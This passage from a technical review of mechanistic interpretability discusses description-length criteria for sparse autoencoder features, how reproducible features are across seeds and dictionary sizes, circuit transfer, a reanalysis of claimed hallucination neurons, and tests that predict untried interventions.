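
The two dictionaries have the same description length when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of only about 0.16. Minimizing description length therefore discourages splitting less than one might expect.

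The last column of the table shows a more basic problem. There are only four possible cases (neither property, A alone, B alone, or both), and we can identify the case from either dictionary, so a code for the case itself has the same length for both. The code lengths differ only if we code each unit separately, as if the units were statistically independent, which wastes bits when they aren't. So if two dictionaries carry the same information, the one with the shorter code is the one whose units are closer to independent.

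The basis with the shortest description may reflect patterns in the data that don't match how the network works. If two features, A and B, nearly always occur together in the training text, the shortest code would include a unit for the pair, even if the network computes them by separate routes and uses them for different purposes.

### Why code the units separately?

Ayonrinde and colleagues defend separate coding with a requirement they call independent additivity. The explanation of several active features should be roughly the sum of their individual explanations. Otherwise, a person would have to know which other features were active, and how strongly, to understand any one of them. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, and far more combinations of three or more, so nobody could learn them all. The requirement also rules out SAEs with non-linear decoders. These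 might compress the activations further, but the meaning of one number in the code could depend on all the rest.

This is a good reason to want separable units, but it concerns what people can understand and doesn't show that a network uses its features separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that, with additive features, we can understand the effect of changing one without considering the others. That is true of the reconstructed vector, where each feature adds its own direction, but it doesn't have to be true of the network's output. Suppose a later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two features. The neuron stays at 0 if one feature is 1 and the other is 0, but it activates if both are 1.

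They also allow one kind of dependence. Every bird is an animal, so a code can first record whether the input mentions an animal and, only if it does, whether that animal is a bird. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and 5% mention a bird. An ordinary SAE with separate units for "bird" and "other animal" has an L0 of 0.20 and uses 0.896 bits. The hierarchical code uses 0.884 bits, the same as a joint code, although its L0 is higher, at 0.25. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that each tree of related features can still be understood without the others. This seems reasonable for shallow trees, but researchers then have to decide how much dependence a reader can handle, and which basis has the shortest description may depend on their answer.

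Bit counts also leave out the length of the description needed to say what a unit means. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures the conciseness of an SAE's explanation by the bits needed for its feature activations, even when the explanation a person reads is in ordinary language. A feature that means "French text" can then take the same number of bits as one whose meaning takes a paragraph to describe.

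### Short codes can merge concepts

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study this conflict between efficiency and meaning in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. They measure the length of a code by its L0, so their results don't include the length needed to name features. They combine this with reconstruction error and a score for polysemanticity. The score is 1 minus the squared cosine similarity between each unit and the true concept it most resembles, averaged over units. A unit that matches one concept scores 0, and one that points midway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5.

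Suppose an SAE has only two units for three concepts that lie along perpendicular directions. A and B occur together on 10% of inputs, A alone on 2%, B alone on 2%, and C alone on 8%. If each unit must represent one concept, the best choice is A and B, which leaves out C and gives an average squared error of 0.08. With one unit for A and B together and another for C, the error falls to 0.04, and L0, the average number of active units, falls from 0.24 to at most 0.22. The merged dictionary is better on both of the usual measures, but it can't distinguish A from B.

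A wider SAE could represent all three concepts separately, but it would need more active units. Mencattini and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, if every unit represents a single concept, L0 and squared error add up to the average number of concepts present. In the example this sum is 0.32. An SAE with merged units can have a lower sum because one active unit accounts for two concepts. If the best SAE at some L0 has merged units, any SAE without them that reconstructs the activations at least as well must have a higher L0.

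They stress that merging depends on how often concepts occur together, and that correlation is at best a rough guide to how often they do. If three independent concepts are each present on 60% of inputs, two single-concept units leave an error of 0.6, but merging two concepts lowers it to 0.48. The difference between co-occurrence and correlation matters less for rare concepts. In this setting, merging two concepts reduces the error only if each is present on more than half of the inputs where the other is, and independent rare concepts don't meet that condition.

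The proofs assume perpendicular concepts that are either fully present or absent, and units that are exact sums of concepts. Mencattini and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, and again found that purer units came with either more active units or more error. They don't expect the exact formulas to hold in real SAEs. This tradeoff is still plausible there, and it agrees with the splitting example, where the shortest code included a unit for two properties that often occurred together.

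Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so Mencattini and colleagues looked for a substitute score. They reasoned that when one SAE has both a lower L0 and a lower error than another, its units should be more polysemantic. None of nine published metrics clearly followed this pattern for SAEs trained on Google's Gemma. In one set of SAEs, a score based on a language model's descriptions of the features ranked the two SAEs opposite to this prediction in 89% of pairs. They concluded that the metrics may be unreliable, but the test is too strict to establish this. Their theorem concerns the best possible SAE at each level of L0 and error, whereas a badly trained SAE can have a higher L0, a higher error and more polysemantic units than another.

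### What should the description describe?

A short code for activations describes what a network represents but can leave out how the network computes it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* instead counts the bits needed to describe the weights that the network uses on each input, a total it calls the mechanistic description length. According to the paper, a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but longer than necessary.

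If there are $C$ parameter components, the cost for one input is

$$\sum_{\text{active } c} \left(\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c\right)$$

where $r_c$ is the number of rank-one pieces in component $c$, and $\alpha$ is the cost of each piece in bits. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and $\alpha$ is 8. If two rank-one pieces always work together, treating them as separate components costs 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits, while merging them into one component costs 10 + 16 = 26. But on an input that needs only one of the pieces, the merged component still costs 26 bits, compared with 18 for the single piece. Merging therefore pays only if the two pieces are needed together often enough.

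Bushnaq and colleagues use nearly the same cost to group VPD's subcomponents into larger components. They work out the threshold for two pieces that are important equally often. If $q$ is the share of one piece's uses on which the other is also important, merging shortens the description when

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 C}{2}$$

In the example, this means $q$ must be above about 62%. If $\alpha$ were 40 instead of 8, $q$ would have to be above about 89%. At $\alpha = 0$, everything merges into one component, the original network. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, every component becomes a single rank-one piece. The researcher therefore chooses the level of detail by setting $\alpha$, before applying the formula.

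Bushnaq and colleagues justify the two terms by imagining two recipients. One already has the full dictionary of components, so we only need to send the names of those that matter on each input. The other receives the explanation of a single input and has no dictionary, so we have to send the weights themselves. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the second recipient. This framing is useful for thinking about $\alpha$, but no value is obviously correct, and they say they didn't tune it carefully. They rarely used the resulting groups, since most subcomponents were fairly easy to interpret individually.

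Description length also partly justifies VPD's penalty on subcomponents that are important too often. Stored numbers have limited precision, and a rounding error in a subcomponent can affect every input where that subcomponent matters. A subcomponent that matters on more inputs therefore needs more bits to keep the total error below a fixed limit, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often it matters. If one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs, splitting it into two that each matter half as often shortens the description.

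All of these measures concern the weights, but Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, including the non-linear steps. They call the length of the weights used "merely a proxy measure" for that. For example, one rank-one piece might write to a single neuron, while another writes to 1,000 neurons that switch on at different thresholds. Both add the same amount to the formula, but the second can take part in a much more complicated calculation. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no general measure of how simple a component's computation is, and describe finding one as an open problem.

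### Proofs as descriptions of a computation

We can also measure an explanation by how much it shortens a proof about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models attended more to larger numbers and copied the number they attended to. Increasing a number by 1 made it receive about 3.4 times as much attention.

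Each proof guarantees that a model's accuracy is at least some value. It combines a general mathematical argument with a calculation on the model's weights, and Gross and colleagues used the number of operations in the calculation as the length of the proof. The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. It needs no understanding and gives the exact accuracy, but it is very long. The shorter proofs rely on facts about how the models work:

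| Facts used | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (brute force) | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The model splits into separate paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| In addition, attention depends mainly on the size of each number | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. Because of a property of attention, if the model is right on the relevant inputs of this kind, it is also right on related inputs with four different numbers. The third proof saves further work by grouping many small numbers and assuming the worst case among them. The guarantee weakens because, as in adversarial ablation, the proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out.

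This approach deals with the lookup table more directly than an SAE's bit count does, because checking inputs one by one makes a proof long. It also favors accurate explanations. Some of the short proofs replace the matrix of attention scores between numbers with its strongest single direction, which ranks the numbers by size. In a typical model, this direction was about 620 times stronger than the next one. When it approximated the matrix better, the guarantee tended to be tighter for a proof of the same length. But even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, the quality of the approximation explained only 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

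A proof can be as short as we like if it guarantees nothing, so researchers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof, just as they have to choose an error tolerance for an SAE. If one basis gave a tighter guarantee than another at every proof length, that would be a good reason to prefer it. If each basis gave the tighter guarantee at some lengths, the choice would depend on the guarantee we needed.

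An explanation may be right even if it gives a poor guarantee. Gross and colleagues tried approximating the individual matrices that produce the attention scores, instead of the combined matrix. Each approximation had a small error, but their proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real total error, which made the guarantee useless. In the actual models the errors mostly didn't build up this way, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. So a basis could match a network's mechanism and still not lead to a short proof. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

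The method is also far from settling the choice between neurons and learned features. The models had no MLPs, and Gross and colleagues couldn't find a much shorter way to check the step that copies the chosen number. They also acknowledge that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the models.

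## Do the units stay the same across inputs, random seeds and dictionary sizes?

Sparsity and description length are scores for a finished set of units, and they don't measure whether a second attempt on the same network would produce the same set. If it wouldn't, some of the units may reflect choices or accidents in the analysis rather than the network itself.

Units can change when researchers change the inputs, the random seed or the dictionary size, and what this implies depends on which one they changed. If a unit plays one role on the prompts where researchers found it and another role elsewhere, their explanation of the unit may hold only for those prompts, or the network may process other inputs differently. If retraining an SAE with a new random seed gives different features, the difference must come from the SAE's training, because the network hasn't changed. If a larger dictionary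 adds, splits or merges features, the list of units depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

### Training the dictionary again

An SAE's features come in no fixed order, so we have to match the features of two SAEs before we can compare them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

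SAEs trained on the same data in the same order can learn different features even when they differ only in their random initial weights. On an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two such SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. On Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42%. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

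Many of these orphan features look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it picked out texts that activate the feature, yet the partner assigned to the feature in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10. So a single SAE misses some interpretable features that turn up in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of what the model uses.

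A comparison of two SAEs can't distinguish a feature that nearly always returns from one that returns half the time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For each feature $i$ in one SAE, they estimated a reappearance probability:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a decoder direction at cosine similarity} \ge 0.7}{95}$$

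In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, a feature reappeared on average in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were close to that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs (stable), and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% (unstable). The average is far higher than the 30% Paulo and Belrose found for Llama, but the two aren't directly comparable because the GPT-2 dictionaries were an eighth of the size and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

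Unstable features also mattered less to GPT-2's loss. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured the loss. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for unstable features being active less often and less strongly. Even so, removing the unstable features changed the loss only a little, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones, which suggests that much of what changes from seed to seed is detail about spelling and formatting. But a feature that matters a great deal on one input in 100,000 would barely affect the average loss.

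As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The share of stable features collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. The result supports using reproducibility as a test, since it distinguished the trained network from the random one.

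### When the reproducible unit is a plane

An unstable feature may still reflect something the network represents. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point in a plane, like the tip of a clock hand. An SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions to reach every point in the plane. One training run might place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

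Both SAEs can rebuild any point exactly. For example, a point at 30 degrees, one unit from the centre, is 1.15 times the first SAE's 0-degree direction plus 0.58 times its 120-degree direction. It is also 1.15 times the second SAE's 60-degree direction plus 0.58 times its 300-degree direction. But the closest directions in the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the features would count as reappearing. The two SAEs span the same plane with different directions, so the plane is the reproducible unit, and the question of which directions are the real ones may have no answer.

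Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different SAEs didn't match individually, but the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted well for those of other SAEs.

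This is good evidence that unstable features share some structure, but that structure is much bigger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features in GPT-2 spanned roughly 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, which is too many for anyone to interpret as a single unit. That space may contain many small planes that researchers could interpret, but nobody has found any yet. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

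The similarity threshold could also overstate agreement, by pairing different features that point in similar directions. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) expected isolated features to be the most reproducible, but found that features with many close neighbours in their own dictionary reappeared more often. This could be an artefact, since a feature in a crowded region might pass the threshold by landing near the wrong neighbour. But the agreement in their SAEs was mostly real. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median activation correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had correlations of at most 0.03.

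Two features that match in direction can still have different effects. Li's *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) ablated a feature in an image model, separately ablated its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. The match passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the original change. A match that changed the output in the same direction but by half as much would only just pass.

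Matches passed at rates of 12%, 41% and 70% in three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches among the features. In the 12% setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed despite encoder and decoder similarities that were both above 0.7. Anyone who plans to edit a model by removing a feature should therefore check the effect of the removal, because similar directions don't guarantee similar effects.

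Li also tried replacing a feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE, but this rarely helped when the original match was poor. The clock example shows why this result doesn't count against the idea of shared planes. For a point at 60 degrees, ablating the first SAE's 0-degree feature subtracts (1, 0). The second SAE has only one active feature at that point, and it points at 60 degrees, so no weighting of it can subtract (1, 0). Removing the whole plane would have the same effect in both SAEs, so a fairer test of shared planes would ablate whole subspaces.

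### Changing the size of the dictionary

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a unique, complete set of units that can't be divided further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call these canonical units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they tested completeness and indivisibility by comparing SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2.

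They tested completeness by stitching, which means copying a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. Suppose the correct amount of some direction is 1 and the smaller SAE already supplies it. Adding a second feature that also supplies 1 brings the total to 2, so the squared error goes from 0 to 1. In that case, the new feature has to replace the old ones.

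Larger SAEs had features of both kinds. For example, the 1,536-feature SAE had one for the phrase "make sure", while no feature in the 768-feature SAE had a similarity to it much above 0.3. On inputs where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose by only half as much. So the smaller dictionary left some things out, rather than just describing the same things more coarsely.

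Larger dictionaries add missing units and, more seriously, recombine existing ones, because using one unit for a combination lowers L0. For example, a large SAE might have a feature for "blue square" where a smaller one uses "blue" and "square" together.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. Theirs described each of 49,152 features using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled features that smaller SAEs had learned directly from activations.

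This shows that many features of large SAEs are partly divisible, but not that the network uses them as combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may include something specific to Einstein that the parts leave out. A direction can also be close to a sum of others even if later layers respond to it as a whole. To find out how later layers respond, we would need to intervene on the parts and the whole separately.

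If a feature is missing, a researcher who needs it can train a larger dictionary. If features are divisible, there may be no best size, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose also found that dictionaries trained from two different seeds shared a smaller proportion of their features as the number of features increased.

### Trying units on new inputs

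Researchers test units on new inputs in two ways, which are easy to confuse and often give conflicting results. They can search for a circuit again on new prompts and count how many parts it shares with the old one, or they can keep the old circuit and measure how well it works on the new prompts.

Circuit searches usually return different parts even when little has changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits found from random resamples of the same prompts had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 at that score. Some of this variation comes from the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that with a more accurate way of scoring edges, circuits from different samples overlapped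 at least as much, and often more.

Changing the wording of the input can change the circuit a great deal or hardly at all. In the same paper, GPT-2's circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. By contrast, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced the circuits models use to grade text, then reworded the grading instructions. In one case the old and new circuits shared about 75% of their edges, slightly more than circuits from two halves of the original data did.

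Low overlap between circuits may mean that a model uses several mechanisms for one task, or only that the search had several equally good parts to choose from. To distinguish these possibilities, Bayat Makou and colleagues studied 75 copying circuits, keeping the task the same and varying how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found for only one group also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

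Those tests might have missed a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablations confirmed that the rules used different parts of the model, and the same tests found differences in both structure and function. This makes the result for copying much more convincing. It also means near-zero overlap between sentence templates doesn't by itself show that GPT-2 has two ways of making verbs agree.

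More direct tests of agreement have found considerable transfer. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a circuit that still worked with new subjects and new verbs. Patching its activations from one sentence template into another was about as effective as patching within a template. The simplest template was an exception, because activations from the other templates worked in it but its own didn't work in them. A circuit can therefore transfer in only one direction, which an overlap score can't show because it is the same in both directions.

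High overlap doesn't reliably predict transfer either. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) studied how models recognise relations between sentences, such as cause or contrast. Circuits from one dataset worked fairly well on others, though not as well as circuits found on those datasets. But when the circuit for one relation was tried on another, greater overlap didn't mean better performance. When a circuit fails to transfer, the model itself may have failed on those inputs too, as *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found for sums written in words.

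### Checking the "hallucination neurons"

Neurons can't vary with an SAE's random seed, but the set of neurons chosen to explain a behaviour can still be unstable. A 2025 paper reported that a tiny set of neurons predicts when a language model will give a false answer and helps cause those answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B.

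They asked the model each question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. Then they trained a linear classifier on the activity of all 348,160 neurons to tell the two groups apart. The training used an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets most weights to exactly zero. The two to ten neurons with nonzero weights were the supposed hallucination neurons.

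This method can choose arbitrarily between similar neurons. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activity. A weight of 2 on A alone gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on each, and the L1 penalty is 2 either way. When real neurons are almost identical, which one the classifier keeps depends on small chance variations in the data. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, would be 4 for A alone and 2 for the pair, so it spreads the weight across both.

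Cavus and colleagues proposed five checks for any claim of this kind. The thresholds are rules of thumb, as they acknowledge.

| Check | Warning sign | Result for Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Do unselected neurons behave almost identically? | More than about 30% of selected neurons have a substitute with a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 have one |
| Does resampling the questions give the same neurons? | Average Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
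| Does an L2 penalty rank the same neurons highest? | Overlap below 50% | 0% to 25% |
| Do random neurons from the same layers have the same effect? | Similar change in accuracy | 49.6% normally, 47.2% without the selected neurons, 48.2% for random ones |
| Do other sets of questions give the same neurons? | Jaccard index near 0 | 0 to 0.29, and no neuron selected for all three sets |

The neurons did predict errors. On biomedical questions, for example, the classifier gave a wrong answer a higher error score than a right one 97% of the time. It also worked on question sets it hadn't seen, even when the method had selected entirely different neurons for the new set. So the model's activity contains an error signal that generalizes to new questions, but many neurons carry it, and the short list is only one sample of them.

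Cavus and colleagues also conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones, but this is less certain. Their significance test compared ablating the selected neurons with leaving the model intact, and ablating random neurons lowered accuracy more than half as much as ablating the selected ones. It is also odd that removing neurons associated with wrong answers made the model less accurate. Damage to the model's other abilities might explain this, but they didn't check for it.

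### Why reproducible units can still be wrong

Agreement between attempts to find a network's units is evidence about the network only if the attempts could have disagreed. The reproducibility of neurons is therefore no reason to prefer the neuron basis, since the architecture fixes the neurons and there is no dictionary size to choose. Two researchers who open the same model will always find the same neurons, even if the weights are random or a neuron responds to five unrelated things. A random rotation of the neurons would be just as reproducible if everyone agreed to use the same one.

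Neurons also lose their advantage if we retrain the network itself. Li cites an early study that matched neurons between two separately trained networks and found that some had a single counterpart, while others matched only as groups spanning similar subspaces. SAEs trained with different seeds show a similar pattern.

Researchers can easily build agreement between runs into a training method. Archetypal SAEs require each feature direction to be close to a weighted average of typical activation vectors, and their inventors reported that they were more stable than ordinary SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that every run had started from the same dictionary, which a clustering algorithm had computed from the data. This shared starting point largely explains why the runs agreed.

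Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs end up agreeing, from stabilisation, where runs that start out different converge. They gave archetypal SAEs random starts and measured the average distance between each feature and its nearest counterpart in another run. After 50 million tokens, this distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, while for ordinary SAEs it fell to about 0.17. When they instead gave ordinary SAEs a shared start, those runs agreed more closely than the archetypal ones. The experiments used small models and one set of training choices, but they undermine most of the original case that archetypal SAEs are more stable.

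### Do better training methods help?

Training SAEs on more data makes their features more stable, up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs of Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that SAE's, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Reconstruction can therefore be good long before the features stabilize. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments.

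The type of SAE matters as well. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each input. An older type penalises the sum of the feature strengths, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. Gerasimov and colleagues compared them on GPT-2:

| Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on feature strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
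| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older type is the most reproducible but reconstructs the activations least well. JumpReLU is almost as accurate as TopK and has about a third as many unstable features. Allowing more active features makes TopK less reproducible. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, 64% of features were stable with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Many features in the 256 setting were almost never active, but even among the others only about 16% were stable.

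Researchers disagree about which SAE types are most consistent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) found that TopK SAEs were more consistent than the older type, and that they reached a consistency of 0.80 with suitable training choices. This is an average similarity between matched features, so it can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is the share of features above a threshold. Differences in how many features are never active may explain part of the disagreement about types.

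In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung require the dot product of each SAE feature's encoder and decoder vectors to be exactly 1. In an ordinary SAE, many features have a dot product near zero, and these tend to be hard to interpret and missing from other runs. With the constraint, different seeds gave more similar dictionaries, nearly every feature was active on some input, and reconstruction generally improved. This is more promising than the archetypal method because it increases agreement without reducing accuracy. But they tested it on only two models, and they measured agreement by comparing the features' directions. Li's results show that features with similar directions can still have different effects.

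Gerasimov and colleagues tried to build a reproducible dictionary out of several unreliable ones. They pooled the features of separately trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its features are more reproducible partly because the method selects for reproducibility, and making one dictionary takes several training runs. During the further training, some features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests those directions help reconstruction.

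## Does the basis predict interventions nobody has tried?

A basis can pass causal tests partly because researchers chose it after seeing the results. Suppose a useless direction has a 5% chance of passing a patching test. A researcher who tries 20 such directions has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes, but that direction still has a 5% chance of passing a new, independent test. Predicting an untried intervention is harder than fitting known results because the researcher must fix the basis and write down what the intervention will do before running it.

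The prediction has to come from the explanation alone. Running the model shows what an intervention does whichever basis someone prefers, so a correct answer found that way is no evidence for the basis.

### A protocol

A fair test of prediction would have five steps:

1. Divide the possible interventions into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Use only the fitting set to choose the basis, the units and their descriptions, and then change nothing.
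3. Write down the expected effect of each test intervention, including its size.
4. Write down what a simple baseline predicts for the same interventions.
5. Run every test intervention, and report the failures along with the successes.

If $E$ is the average squared difference between predicted and measured effects, the result can be summed up as

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{basis}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}$$

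Suppose four test interventions change a logit difference by −2.0, −0.1, −1.5 and 0. A baseline that always predicts −1.0, the average effect in the fitting set, has an $E$ of 0.765. If the explanation predicts −1.6, 0, −1.2 and −0.2, its $E$ is 0.075 and its skill is about 0.9. A skill of 0 would mean the explanation predicts no better than the baseline.

The gradient $g$ of the output is a more demanding baseline. For a small change $\Delta h$ in an activation vector, the effect on the output is approximately

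$$g \cdot \Delta h = (Rg)\cdot(R\,\Delta h)$$

for any rotation $R$. The estimate is the same in every rotated basis, so predicting the effects of small changes can't favour one of them. Only larger changes, where the effect stops being proportional to the change, can separate the bases.

Testing combinations of units is useful because the effects of removing each unit alone don't always add up. Suppose a later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, and the units $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so the neuron's value is 1. Removing either unit lowers the value to 0. Someone who added up these two effects would predict that removing both units lowers the value by 2, but it falls by only 1.

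The test interventions also need to differ enough from those used for fitting. New sentences from the same template are a weak test. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps passed it but did badly on new names. New combinations, new strengths and a switch from patching to ablation are harder tests. Each experiment below follows some of these steps.

### Steering neurons

Arora and colleagues tested two-step reasoning by giving Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, they used RelP to find neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total of the five highest logits, then excluded 12 by hand, which left 257.

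An earlier project had a language model write 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron, and kept the one that best allowed another model to predict the neuron's activations. These descriptions are a good starting point for predictions because nobody wrote them with state capitals in mind. But Arora and colleagues picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters labeled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some of the labels are loose. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

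They then steered each cluster by multiplying its neurons' activations by a fixed factor. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 is the same as zero ablation, and a negative factor reverses the signs. They chose one factor between −4 and 4 for each cluster. Steering changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

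Five successes out of six is encouraging, but the factor could vary, and some factor in that range might change the top answer for many sets of neurons. A stricter test would fix the factor beforehand and also apply it to random neurons from the 257. The same kind of control weakened the case for the hallucination neurons.

Their test of a single neuron comes closer to a prediction. They took the "say a capital" neuron with the highest score, whose description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals, and steered it on all 50 questions with factors from 0 to 2. In most of them, they could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron came from the circuit for one question, so steering it on the others tested whether its effect generalized. If the neuron only helped the model answer questions in general, we would not expect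 the state to replace the capital so often. The result suggests that the model finds the state first and that this neuron helps with the step from state to capital.

### Rewriting one piece of a weight matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to make a more specific prediction. They wanted their small language model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" instead of ")" after the ":". They couldn't just change what follows every colon, because colons are also common outside emoticons.

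In the third of the model's four layers, they found six subcomponents of the MLP's output matrix that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon. They took one of them, kept its read direction $V_c$, and replaced its write direction $U_c$ with the direction that raises the logit of "o":

$$U_c V_c^{T} \;\rightarrow\; -s\,\hat{u}_o V_c^{T}$$

Here $\hat{u}_o$ is a unit vector in that direction and $s$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because $V_c^T x$ is negative when this subcomponent is active. If the explanation is right, the edited model should predict "o" inside emoticons and otherwise behave as before.

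The edit did raise the probability of "o". Bushnaq and colleagues measured its side effects by the KL divergence between the original and edited models. They measured this first on the 20 tokens before and after each place where the subcomponent mattered, and then on all tokens in the dataset where the subcomponent didn't matter. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to a weight matrix, to produce "o" in the same places with as few side effects as possible.

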